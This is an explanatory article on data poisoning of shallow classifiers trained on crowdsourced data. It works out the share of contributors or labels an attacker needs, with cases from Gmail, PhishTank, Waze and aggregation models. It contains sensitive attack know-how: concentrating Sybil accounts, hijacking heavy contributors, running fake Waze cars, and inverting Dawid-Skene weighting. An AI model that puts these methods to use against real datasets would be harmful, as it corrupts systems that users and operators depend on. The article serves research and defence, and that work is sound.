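# How much of a crowdsourced training dataset an attacker must control to break a shallow classifier

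## What it means to break a classifier by poisoning its data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A common target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A classifier learns from a dataset in which each record pairs features (the words in an email, the readings of a motion sensor) with a label, the class that somebody assigned to it. Anyone who can corrupt enough records can change what the classifier learns without altering its code.

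Crowdsourced datasets are easy to poison because their records or labels come from outside contributors, most of whom the collector has never met. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker may only need to open a user account. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described groups of spammers that reported spam to Gmail in bulk as "not spam", and counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Part of Gmail's defence was a large linear classifier, which is shallow because it lacks the many stacked learned layers of a deep neural network.

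A classifier's breakpoint is the smallest share of contributors or records an attacker must control to make it fail by some stated test. The two shares can differ widely because one contributor may submit a thousand records and another only ten. Published breakpoints range from under 1% to over 60%. Part of that range reflects real differences in vulnerability, and part comes from differences in what studies counted and how they defined failure.

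### Two ways to build a dataset from a crowd

In one form of crowdsourcing, each record comes from a single contributor, who supplies features and label together. Spam reports work this way. So does the phone-sensor collection that Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, had in mind: people carry a phone that records their movements, and they tell the app whether they are walking, sitting or lying down. A malicious contributor walks and reports "standing". Unless the collector filters submissions, that record goes straight into training. (Shahid and colleagues simulated the crowd. Their data came from 30 volunteers, and the people who ran the collection had labelled it from video.)

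In the other form, the collector already holds the items and asks several contributors to label each one. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of this kind, in which 38 workers scored the sentiment of 700 documents. Each document went to 10 workers, a number called the redundancy. The collector then merges the answers, a step called label aggregation, so a malicious contributor has to outweigh the honest ones on the same item to corrupt its label. The attacker controls only the labels, not the features.

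In both forms one person may run many accounts, called Sybil accounts, so a share of accounts need not be a share of people.

### How shallow classifiers turn labels into decisions

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Training finds the weights that minimize the total penalty over all records. Each record's penalty is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the weighted sum, with its sign reversed if the record is labelled as the negative class. A mislabelled record far on the wrong side of the decision boundary has a large negative margin, and its penalty grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it influences the weights.

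A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the same kind of weighted sum with a different penalty, max(0, 1 − m). Correctly classified records with a margin m above 1 have zero penalty, and removing them would not move the boundary. The records that determine the boundary are called support vectors. Flipping the label of a record that has no influence on the boundary can turn it into a support vector.

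Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the counts as if the features were independent. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter closely related to naive Bayes. SpamBayes scores a word by its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. A word found in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 40 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.2, which is evidence that a message is legitimate. If the filter then trains on 100 more emails that contain the word and are labelled as spam, the score rises to 0.73. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the message. By default, it classifies a message as spam above 0.9, legitimate up to 0.15 and "unsure" in between.

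Nearest neighbours has almost no training phase. It finds the k stored records closest to a new input and returns their most common label. A wrong label affects only predictions for nearby inputs, and a larger k requires the attacker to place more wrong labels near an input to change its prediction.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features and assigns it the most common label among the training records in the same leaf. If the tree grows until its leaves hold only a few records, one wrong label can determine a leaf's prediction. A random forest trains many trees on random resamples of the data and combines their votes, which tends to reduce the effect of isolated errors. Boosting trains trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees. When the model predicts the true label of a mislabelled record, boosting counts that as an error, so later trees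 keep trying to fit the wrong label.

### What the attacker changes, and what that takes

Random label flipping is the easiest attack to carry out. The attacker gives wrong labels to randomly chosen records and leaves their features unchanged, which requires control over some labels but no knowledge of the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) drew a fixed fraction of the training images at random and replaced each label with a random incorrect one. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes label flipping as a simple black-box attack, one that needs little or no knowledge of the system. NIST also warns that breaking a whole model this way may take a large percentage of poisoned records.

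Chosen flips also change only labels, but the attacker picks the records where a wrong label does the most harm. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) defined the problem as finding the p records whose flipped labels, after the learner has trained on them, best serve the attacker's objective. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 records out of 1,000. Their attack is therefore greedy. It flips the one label that most raises the error on a validation set, keeps that flip, and looks for the next. This requires access to the training data and the learning algorithm, and the power to relabel any record the search selects. A contributor who can label only the records the platform assigns has much less access and power. In practice, a search meant to choose harmful flips can also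 end up making random ones. Shahid and colleagues designed a search that draws random sets of flips and keeps the most harmful set, but they ran it with settings that stop after a single draw, so their results measure random flips.

An attacker who inserts records writes new examples, including their features. The knowledge this takes varies widely. Steinhardt and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the clean data and the defender's algorithm, which NIST would call white-box. The attacker in Nelson and colleagues' work needs only an English dictionary. This attacker sends emails containing all 98,568 of the dictionary's words, and once the filter trains on them as spam, ordinary words begin to count against legitimate mail. The attacker doesn't need to control the label, because the emails really are spam.

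Trigger attacks, also called backdoors, add a pattern to some of the training data. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square into the corner of some 28 × 28 pixel training images and relabelled those images as class 0. A model trained on them behaves almost normally on images without the square but classifies images with it as 0. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model but must control some of the training data and also add the pattern to the inputs that the finished model is to get wrong. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

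### Why printed percentages do not line up

Suppose an attacker adds 30 records to 1,000 clean ones. The added ratio is 30 divided by the 1,000 clean records, or 3%, and the record share is 30 divided by the 1,030 records in the final dataset, or 2.9%. In general, an added ratio r is a record share of r/(1 + r). *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses this conversion. The two measures are nearly equal at 3%, but an added ratio of 30% is a record share of 23%, and an added ratio of 100% is a share of one half. Lu and colleagues mention attacks on neural networks that do noticeable damage only at added ratios beyond 100%, where most of the training set is poison.

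Papers report the amount of poison either as a ratio of added data to original data or as a share of the enlarged set, often without saying which. When Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a movie-review classifier from 12% to 23% with "3% poisoned data", the 3% was a ratio to the original data. Nelson and colleagues added 101 emails to 10,000 and called it 1%. The extra email shows that they meant the share of the enlarged set, since 100 would have been 1% of the original. Printed figures can also be wrong. The same paper describes 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 as 16% of the original number, when the correct figure is 6%.

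Flipping labels adds no records to the dataset, so 30 flips among 1,000 records give a record share of exactly 3%. Unlike insertion, flipping also reduces the number of clean records. An attacker who flips labels to reach a record share of 10% leaves 900 of 1,000 records clean. An attacker who reaches the same share by insertion adds 111 records, and all 1,000 clean records remain to offset their effect.

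Papers also measure attack size in other ways. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled a fraction of the truck recordings in a traffic dataset as cars. A fraction of one class is a far smaller fraction of the whole dataset, and this attack corrupted under 0.5% of all labels. (The classifier was a neural network, so the figure does not carry over to shallow classifiers.) *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a paper on provable defences, measures a general attack by the number of records inserted plus the number removed, so replacing one record counts as two changes while flipping its label counts as one. Fang and colleagues count malicious workers as a fraction of all workers, including the malicious ones, so a 10% attack on 38 honest workers adds four malicious workers (38 × 0.1/0.9, rounded down).

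### When a classifier counts as broken

Statisticians have long used the term "breakdown point" for the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can make an estimate useless. It is less obvious when a classifier counts as useless. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* proposes that a classification tree has broken down once it does no better than a random guess. A slightly stricter test is collapse, which occurs when accuracy on clean, unseen test records falls to the level achieved by always guessing the most common class.

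A classifier counts as broken here if poisoning lowers its test accuracy by at least ten percentage points compared with the same learner trained on clean data. The ten-point threshold is a convention, chosen because a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance or tuning on most test sets.

Neither measure captures an attack with a narrow goal, such as sending a competitor's email to the spam folder. The criterion for such an attack is success on its chosen target, which may be a single prediction, a whole class, or every input that carries a trigger. Success is all-or-nothing for a single prediction but a rate for a class or a trigger, so in those two cases the breakpoint depends on the rate required.

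What counts as breaking a classifier can vary widely, as an invented example shows. A spam filter starts at 90% accuracy, and 60% of the test emails are legitimate, so always guessing "legitimate" would score 60%. The attacker wants the filter to send one company's emails to the spam folder, but will settle for half of them. Those emails make up 2% of the test set.

| Record share | Test accuracy | Target emails sent to spam |
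|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 2% | 89% | 30% |
| 5% | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 15% | 80% | 95% |
| 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |

For the same filter and attack, the breakpoint is 5% for success on the target, 15% for material loss and 40% for collapse. This order can change. If 95% of the emails were legitimate and the clean filter scored 98%, a three-point drop to 95% would count as collapse but fall well short of material loss.

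The same difference appears in real experiments. Khan and Abusaqer trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest on two sets of small images. Randomly flipping the labels of 20% of the records lowered accuracy by at most 7.1 points, so none of the three learners reached material loss. When 5% of the records carried a trigger, the attack worked on 97% to 100% of the test images stamped with it, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.7 points. The study therefore supports an answer of "more than 20%" if breaking a classifier means causing material loss, or "5% at most" if it means getting a trigger to work.

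Researchers do not apply any of these criteria consistently. Shahid and colleagues called all their models "literally useless" at 15% flipped labels, though their random forest still scored 56%, down from 92%. That is a heavy material loss but far from collapse, because the task had six activities and always guessing the most common one would be right less than 20% of the time. Nelson and colleagues judged their filter by how much legitimate mail it marked as spam or "unsure", arguing that a user who has to search the unsure folder gains little from having a filter. For linear classifiers, *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) uses a geometric definition from earlier work: the smallest share of changed records that can turn the decision boundary by at least 90 degrees. This definition describes the fitted weights and does not directly give the loss of accuracy.

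The shares an experiment tests also limit how precisely it can locate the breakpoint. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, report that studies typically restrict the attacker to less than 30% of the records. If a learner survives every share tested, its breakpoint is above the highest one. If it survives one share but fails at the next, its breakpoint is between the two.

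## From compromised contributors to poisoned records

If each record comes from a single contributor and the collector filters nothing out, the attacker's share of the records depends on the share of contributors they control and on how many records compromised and honest contributors each submit.

### Converting contributor share to record share

Take a crowd of N contributors, of whom an attacker controls a fraction c. Malicious contributors submit a records each on average, and honest contributors submit h. The attacker therefore supplies c·N·a records and everyone else supplies (1 − c)·N·h. Dividing the attacker's records by the total cancels N:

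record share = c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·h)

If malicious and honest contributors submit at the same rate, the attacker's share of the records equals the malicious share of contributors. If 5% of contributors are malicious and each submits five times the usual number of records, the attacker supplies 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 records for every 0.95 from honest contributors, so the attacker's share of the records is 0.25/1.20, or 20.8%. If the collector caps submissions at the usual number, that share returns to 5%.

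Solving the formula for the contributor share gives s/(s + k(1 − s)), the share of contributors an attacker needs to reach a record share s. Here k = a/h is the number of records a malicious contributor submits for each one from an honest contributor.

| Record share wanted | Contributor share needed, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 15% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
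| 30% | 30% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

This assumes that malicious contributors corrupt every record they submit. Some may also submit good records to look reliable. If they corrupt only a fraction f of their records, the numerator becomes f·c·a and the denominator does not change, so an attacker who submits 20.8% of the records and corrupts half of them poisons 10.4% of the dataset.

An insider who controls no contributors can still poison as large a share of the records as they are willing to risk. *Poisoning Behavioral-based Worker Selection in Mobile Crowdsensing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nasser, Alagha and colleagues, 2025) studies mobile crowdsensing, in which a platform pays people to collect data with their phones. The attacker has access to the platform and replaces part of a worker's stored history with generated records. The platform trains a separate model on each worker's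 history, so the relevant share is the fraction of that worker's records that the attacker replaces.

### Why one heavy contributor can be worth hundreds of accounts

A small crowd can produce a large dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that 387 workers wrote over 400,000 sentences for one crowdsourced language dataset, and 99 workers created more than 100,000 examples for another. Those 99 workers each supplied about 1% of the data on average, but the paper also reports that a few annotators create the vast majority of the examples.

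An attacker who can choose whom to compromise may need only a few accounts to control a large share of the records. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 contributors, one of whom supplies 20% of the records. Taking over that person's account gives the attacker 0.1% of the contributors but 20% of the records. An attacker who instead creates new accounts of average output needs 250 of them to control the same share of records (1,000 × 0.2/0.8). Hijacking the account also removes that person's honest records from the dataset, whereas adding new accounts leaves them in place.

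The formula doesn't account for when an account is hijacked. Unless the platform lets users edit old submissions, the attacker controls only what the account submits after the takeover. If the takeover happens halfway through the collection and everyone's pace stays constant, hijacking the account that contributes 20% of the records gives the attacker control of only 10% of the finished dataset. The collector also knows who the heavy contributors are and can focus its checks on them.

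An attacker who cannot choose targets and compromises 1% of contributors at random will control, on average, 1% of the records. If a few contributors supply most of the records, the attacker will usually control far less than 1%, but in rare cases will compromise a very heavy contributor and control far more.

### What a submission cap can and cannot do

The cap worked neatly in the first example because every honest contributor submitted the same number of records. Suppose instead that, of 100 honest contributors, 90 submit 10 records each and 10 submit 1,000 each, for a total of 10,900. Malicious accounts make up 5% of the whole crowd and submit as many records as the rules allow.

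| Cap per contributor | Attacker's record share | Honest records kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 21.7% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 9% |

Only the tightest cap on records per contributor reduces the attacker's share of records to the share of contributors they control, and it discards 91% of the honest data. A looser cap still helps, but the attacker will submit right up to it while most honest contributors stay well below.

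Caps also encourage attackers to open Sybil accounts, because a cap limits a but not c. If everyone submits up to the cap, an attacker facing n honest contributors needs n·s/(1 − s) accounts to control a share s of the records, or about 176 accounts for a 15% share when n is 1,000. The cap's protection is therefore worth roughly the cost of opening and running those accounts, which for some services has been close to nothing.

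### Two malicious clients among ten honest ones

The best-known small experiment on Sybil accounts comes from federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data into one dataset. Each device, or client, computes a change to the model from its own records and sends the change, but not the records, to a central server. The server averages the changes, weighting each client by the number of examples it reports having, and sends the new model back.

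In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a softmax classifier, the many-class version of logistic regression, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest clients each held all the images of a single digit. In each of 3,000 rounds, every client computed its update from 50 randomly drawn examples. The researchers then added one or two malicious clients whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s.

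| | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor share | 0% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two malicious clients were enough to erase a digit because both targeted only that digit. Only one honest client held any 1s, so one malicious client supplied as much evidence about that digit as the honest clients did, and two supplied twice as much. More generally, suppose the target class makes up a fraction q of the honest records, and the attacker controls a share s of all records and uses all of them against that class. The attacker then supplies s/(s + (1 − s)q) of the records relevant to the class. With q = 0.1, an attacker with 9.1% of all records supplies half of the relevant ones, and an attacker with 16.7% supplies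 two thirds.

Two malicious clients had this much effect because the crowd had only ten honest members. With 1,000 honest clients and the same mix of digits, the attacker would need about 200 malicious ones to gain the same advantage, so the share of contributors is the figure that applies to larger crowds. About a ninth of MNIST's test images are 1s, so overall accuracy fell by roughly 5 points with one malicious client and 12 with two. An attack that concentrates on one class therefore starts to cause material loss when the attacker controls somewhere between 9% and 17% of contributors.

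Fung and colleagues regard poisoning a subset of the updates in federated learning as functionally the same as poisoning a subset of centralized training data, and their malicious clients did train in the ordinary way on mislabelled images. However, a collector with a pooled crowdsourced dataset could look at the images, see 1s labelled as 7s, and delete exact copies. The server in federated learning cannot see the images and has to rely on each client to report how much data it holds, so a client can inflate its weight by cloning its examples.

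### Corrupting a pooled dataset source by source

*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) is closer to the situation of a collector with a pooled dataset. Its experiments used 37,322 photographs of animals. A neural network and a further compression step reduced each photograph to 100 numbers, from which a logistic regression predicted whether the animal had some attribute, such as being black. The experimenters divided most of the photographs at random into 60 groups of 500. They kept one group clean as a reference set, treated the other 59 as untrusted sources, and corrupted anywhere from none to all of them.

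The experiments used six kinds of corruption. One gave every record in the source the same label, one shuffled the labels, and one shuffled the features. The other three damaged the photographs, for instance by blurring them. With 85 attributes to predict, this made 510 combinations of task and corruption, and each ran 100 times. The experiments compared logistic regression on the pooled data with a robust method that gives less weight to sources that disagree with the reference set.

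| Corrupted sources | Contributor share | Record share | Combinations in which pooling did significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 59 | 17% | 17% | 115 of 510 (23%) |
| 20 of 59 | 34% | 33% | 267 of 510 (52%) |
| 30 of 59 | 51% | 50% | 370 of 510 (73%) |
| 40 of 59 | 68% | 67% | 438 of 510 (86%) |

(The record share is slightly lower than the contributor share in places because the clean reference set is part of the pooled data.)

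"Significantly worse" means that the gap between the two methods' average errors exceeded the sum of their standard deviations. That gap could be only a point or two, so the table does not show where the breakpoint is in the ten-point sense. It does show that corrupting a sixth of the sources often has no clear effect on a plain logistic regression, while corrupting a third does avoidable harm about half the time. These counts are hard to apply to a deliberate attack because they average over all six kinds of corruption, and an attacker would choose the most damaging one.

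The sources are also more alike than real contributors would be, because each is a random sample of the same photographs. The same paper includes an experiment with sources that do differ, using reviews of 957 Amazon products, with 100 labelled reviews of each for training. The task was to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones. With no attacker, logistic regression had an average error of 31.2% when trained on the reviews of all the products and 30.1% when trained only on the 100 reviews of the product in question. Differences among honest sources can reduce accuracy too, so the fair baseline for a poisoning experiment is the same crowd without the attacker.

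### Experiments on phone and sensor data

Shahid and colleagues flipped individual records scattered across all the volunteers, so their phone activity recognition experiment doesn't measure the effect of compromising a given share of contributors. The data would suit such a test, since every record belongs to an identifiable person. The training data came from 75% of the 30 volunteers, about 22 people. If all of them contributed equally, one person's records would make up roughly 4.5% of the training set.

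With 5% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 86% to 65% for the decision tree, from 96% to 83% for XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees), and from 92% to 84% for the random forest. The random forest's drop was short of material loss. Based on these figures, a single dishonest volunteer might be enough to break the decision tree and XGBoost.

That conversion may be wrong. One person's records share a gait and a way of carrying the phone, so the wrong labels would cluster in one region of the feature space instead of spreading across it. The test volunteers are different people, and most might not resemble the dishonest one. The losses are also much steeper than those Khan and Abusaqer measured with random flips on images. Relabeling all of one volunteer's records, retraining, and repeating with two volunteers and then three would settle the matter.

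In *Poisoning Attack Anticipation in Mobile Crowdsensing*, Prud'Homme and Kantarci (2021) of the University of Ottawa generated poisoned data for a black-box attack with a self-organizing map, a small neural network that places similar records close together on a grid. According to Nasser and colleagues, the classifiers under attack recognized human activities.

In the Ottawa study's main result, accuracy fell by 18% to 22% across various classifiers, some of which held up as the number of poisoned samples grew. The abstract does not make clear whether the fall is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy, but either would be a material loss for any classifier that began above about 56%. The abstract also doesn't give the share of contributors compromised or records poisoned for this result, and at least one of those is needed to calculate a breakpoint.

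*SHIELD* (Gisdakis, Giannetsos and Papadimitratos, 2015) does give a share, though for a system with a built-in defence. The system collects sensor reports from the public and tries to discard the faulty ones. It first groups the early reports from each area, treating the dense majority as sound and the rest as faulty. It then trains a random forest, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on those labels, and the three vote on every later report. The tests added faulty reports to readings from 40 real sensors at a convention centre and to simulated traffic reports from 250 drivers.

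The system still described conditions accurately when 45% of the reports were faulty. That is also 45% of the contributors, because Gisdakis and colleagues assume that nobody can hold two identities and that the server accepts reports from every device at the same rate. If the server instead accepted five times as many reports from each malicious device as from each honest one, 14% of the contributors would supply 45% of the reports.

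The design also depends on an honest majority in each area, not just in the crowd as a whole. The simulated attackers forge their locations to concentrate on areas where they can outnumber the honest users. Fung and colleagues' malicious clients had the same advantage with the digit 1.

Few experiments give the share of contributors an attacker controls. Nasser and colleagues found only a limited number of attacks on crowdsensing systems that use machine learning. Among the experiments here, the one that corrupts a pooled dataset source by source uses simulated sources, and the ones on phone data don't give the number of malicious people. For a real crowd, the share of contributors needed to break an undefended shallow classifier therefore mostly has to be calculated from a record share, using the formula and an estimate of k.

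### Contributor shares in deployed systems

PhishTank, a public list of phishing websites, shows how extreme k can become. Anyone may report a suspicious address, and other users then vote on whether it is phishing. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 addresses that users reported between February and September 2007. The 3,798 participants averaged 53 reports each, but the two largest submitters supplied 93,588 and 31,910. Both were anti-phishing organizations that passed on their own unverified feeds.

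PhishTank's largest account was 0.03% of the contributors and held 47% of the records. An attacker would have needed about 3,300 new accounts of average output to reach the same share, nearly doubling the number of participants. Without the top two submitters, the average drops from 53 reports per account to 20. An attacker who compromised 1% of the accounts at random and missed those two would typically have held around 0.4% of the records.

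Moore and Clayton found that the number of reports per user follows a power law. The probability that a user submits x reports falls off as x^(−α), with α about 1.64 among the more active users. When α is below 2, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of any actual crowd depends heavily on its few most active members, and a collector cannot reliably estimate h in the conversion formula from a small sample. Moore and Clayton concluded that subverting one very active participant could undermine such a system, even though the usual argument for crowds is that many honest opinions outweigh a few bad ones.

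An attacker who hijacks a heavy contributor's account gains credibility as well as volume. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who had submitted only once, but just 1.2% of those from the top submitters. A collector might reasonably trust experienced contributors more as a result, which would make their accounts even more valuable to steal. Just 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes, but attacks on votes belong with attacks on merged labels.

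People outside the crowd can also affect its records. One criminal group put a unique web address in each of its spam emails, and honest users reported them. These reports made up 60% of all submissions but pointed to only 3,260 domains. The reports were correct, so they did not poison the data, but a classifier trained on the raw list would have learned mostly about that group.

The navigation app Waze illustrates the other route, which uses accounts that are easy to create. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, wrote a script that could register 1,000 accounts a day. A laptop could run the real app in only ten phone emulators at once, so they worked out how the app communicates with Waze's servers and imitated it with a lightweight program. One ordinary server could then run 1,000 virtual cars using 11% of its memory and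 2% of its processor. Newer versions of the app required phone verification, but older interfaces still allowed registration without it.

Waze trained no classifier on these reports. It combined drivers' speeds into an estimate for each stretch of road, so what the experiment measured was how many fake drivers it took to distort that estimate. On an empty road, one slow virtual car was always enough to create a traffic jam on the map. Where other drivers were present, the attacker had to outnumber them. Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze used a weighted average that favoured the larger group:

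displayed speed = (majority's speed × majority's size + average speed × minority's size) / total number of cars

Suppose some cars on a highway report 65 mph and others report 10, and the map shows congestion below 40 mph. With two slow cars and three fast ones, the formula gives 56 mph, so the map shows no congestion. Replacing one of the fast cars with a slow one lowers the result to 19 mph, and the map shows a jam. An attacker therefore needs to control around half of the drivers on that stretch of road at that moment, which may be a tiny share of the app's users, who numbered about 50 million in 2013. To avoid misleading real drivers, the researchers ran these tests on deserted roads, mostly in the early hours of the morning, and used their own virtual cars as the honest traffic.

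The proposed defence was to make fake accounts hard to run in bulk again. Two phones would occasionally prove that they were near each other by exchanging a code over short-range Wi-Fi, and over time these meetings would link real users into a dense network. Virtual cars cannot physically meet real drivers, so an attacker with a thousand accounts and two physical phones would connect to that network only through those two phones. The remaining accounts would stand out as a cluster with almost no connections to real drivers.

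Accounts of real-world poisoning rarely include the numbers needed to calculate a contributor share. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, lists crowdsourced labelling as one way poison can enter a model. His four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites, and a research attack on models that predict doses of the drug warfarin. None of them involves a shallow classifier trained on crowdsourced records, and his summary covers how the corrupted material got in and what it did, but not how many contributors were behind it.

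## When several contributors label the same record

When the collector merges several contributors' labels into one, the number of contributors an attacker must control to corrupt a record depends on how many labels the record gets, how accurate the honest contributors are, and how the collector combines the labels.

### Where a majority vote breaks

Suppose a task has two classes. Honest contributors label a record correctly with probability p, malicious contributors always answer wrongly, and a share q of the labels comes from malicious contributors. The probability that any one label is wrong is then

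w = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The first term is the attacker's labels and the second is honest mistakes. A majority vote magnifies whichever answer is more common. While w is below 1/2, collecting more labels per record pushes the error rate of the merged labels toward zero. Once w passes 1/2, more labels push it toward 100%. Setting w to 1/2 and solving for q gives the breakpoint:

q = 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest contributors are right 80% of the time, the breakpoint is 37.5%. The attacker needs less than half of the labels because honest contributors' mistakes also count towards the wrong answer. The breakpoint would be 50% if honest contributors were always right, but it falls to 28.6% at 70% accuracy and 16.7% at 60%, so tasks that are hard to label are much easier to attack.

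An attacker damages the merged labels well before reaching the breakpoint. The table shows the share of merged labels that are wrong when p is 0.8 and contributors are assigned to each record at random.

| Malicious share of labels | 1 label per record | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.1% | 16.6% |
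| 30% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| 37.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 45% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 65.9% |

At a malicious share of 20%, going from three labels per record to five raises the labeling cost by two thirds and reduces error by only about four points. Modest redundancy is also better at correcting honest mistakes than at resisting an attack. Compared with an honest crowd, an attacker with a 20% share adds 16 points of error when each record has one label, about 19 points with three or five labels, and still 15 points with eleven.

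The formula uses the share of labels an attacker controls, which, like the share of records, can differ from the share of contributors. On PhishTank, for example, an attacker who took over the 25 moderators' accounts would have controlled 74% of the votes with under 1% of the participants.

Contributors who answer at random do far less harm than contributors who lie. A random answer to a two-class question is right half the time, so w becomes q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − p). This stays below 1/2 as long as some honest contributors remain and do better than chance. If half of the labels are random and p is 0.8, w is 0.35, about the same as when 19% of the labels are deliberate lies.

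### How the Dawid-Skene model weights contributors

A majority vote counts everyone equally. Many collectors instead use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each contributor is and weights the answers accordingly. The standard one is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out its steps for two classes, 0 and 1. Each contributor has two unknown ratings: α, the probability of answering 1 when the true label is 1, and β, the probability of answering 0 when the true label is 0. The collector doesn't know the true labels either, so the model estimates the labels and the ratings in turn:

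1. Start from provisional labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Rate each contributor against those labels. For α, take the records the contributor labelled that are probably 1s, and find what fraction of them the contributor called 1. Do the same with 0s for β.
3. Recompute each record's label from the ratings. If A₁ is the probability of seeing exactly these answers when the true label is 1, multiplied by the overall share of 1s, and A₀ is the same quantity for 0, then the probability that the label is 1 is A₁/(A₁ + A₀).
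4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then assign label 1 wherever its probability exceeds one half.

Step 3 amounts to a weighted vote. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the Dawid-Skene model, plain majority voting and several other methods all fit one weighted-vote formula and differ only in the weights. For a contributor who is equally good at both classes, with accuracy a, the Dawid-Skene weight is ln(a/(1 − a)). This weight is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1.39 for someone who is right 20% of the time. A negative weight means the answer counts as evidence for the opposite label.

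In the table's crowd with 20% of labels malicious and five labels per record, the majority vote gets 25.1% of records wrong, so the first ratings are poor. They still separate the two groups, because an honest contributor agrees with the provisional labels 78% of the time and a malicious one 45% of the time. These rates give weights of 1.28 and −0.18, so the honest contributors decide nearly every record in the next round. The labels then improve, and the malicious contributors' ratings fall further.

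Miao and colleagues conclude that a few contributors who always disagree with the majority will have almost no influence on the result. Once the model has identified a contributor who always lies, the formula for the weights even lets it reverse that person's answers and treat them as correct labels.

### How the weighting can invert

When the malicious share rises to 45%, the majority vote gets 61.1% of records wrong, and malicious contributors are now rated higher than honest ones (77% against 63%). A malicious answer therefore has more than twice the weight of an honest one (1.22 against 0.53), so the second round of labels is worse than the first. The process settles with the malicious contributors rated nearly perfect and the honest ones rated as wrong most of the time, and nearly every merged label is the reverse of the truth.

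The model cannot detect this, because the two readings of the data fit equally well. If every 0 and 1 in the true labels is swapped, and the model's ratings of the contributors are changed to match, the probability of the observed answers stays the same. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry in two related models and relies on a suitable starting point to reach the right solution. The usual starting point is the majority vote, which an attacker can control.

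In this idealised crowd the breakpoint is again 37.5%. At that share the first round gives honest and malicious contributors the same rating, 69%, so the model cannot distinguish them. Reliability weighting therefore leaves the breakpoint against a crude attacker unchanged. It removes most of the damage below the breakpoint but makes failure above it more abrupt and more complete.

### Measured breakpoints for merged labels

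In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested eight aggregation methods on two real datasets. In the Product dataset, 176 contributors judged whether 8,315 pairs of product descriptions referred to the same item, with three answers per pair. In PosSent, 85 contributors judged whether 1,000 tweets about companies were positive or negative, with 20 answers per tweet. The researchers added simulated malicious contributors, whose share of the crowd ranged from 0% to 60% in steps of ten percentage points.

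When the malicious contributors always answered wrongly, majority voting lost accuracy almost linearly from the start. The Dawid-Skene model and three other methods that estimate reliability lost less accuracy when attackers were few, then fell to zero once the malicious share passed 40% to 50%. On a two-class task, zero accuracy is far worse than guessing and is what an inverted solution would produce. Honest contributors were about 79% accurate on Product and 80% on PosSent, so the formula gives a breakpoint of about 37% for both. The measured collapse came slightly later, but the malicious share rose in steps of ten points, which is too coarse to read much into the difference.

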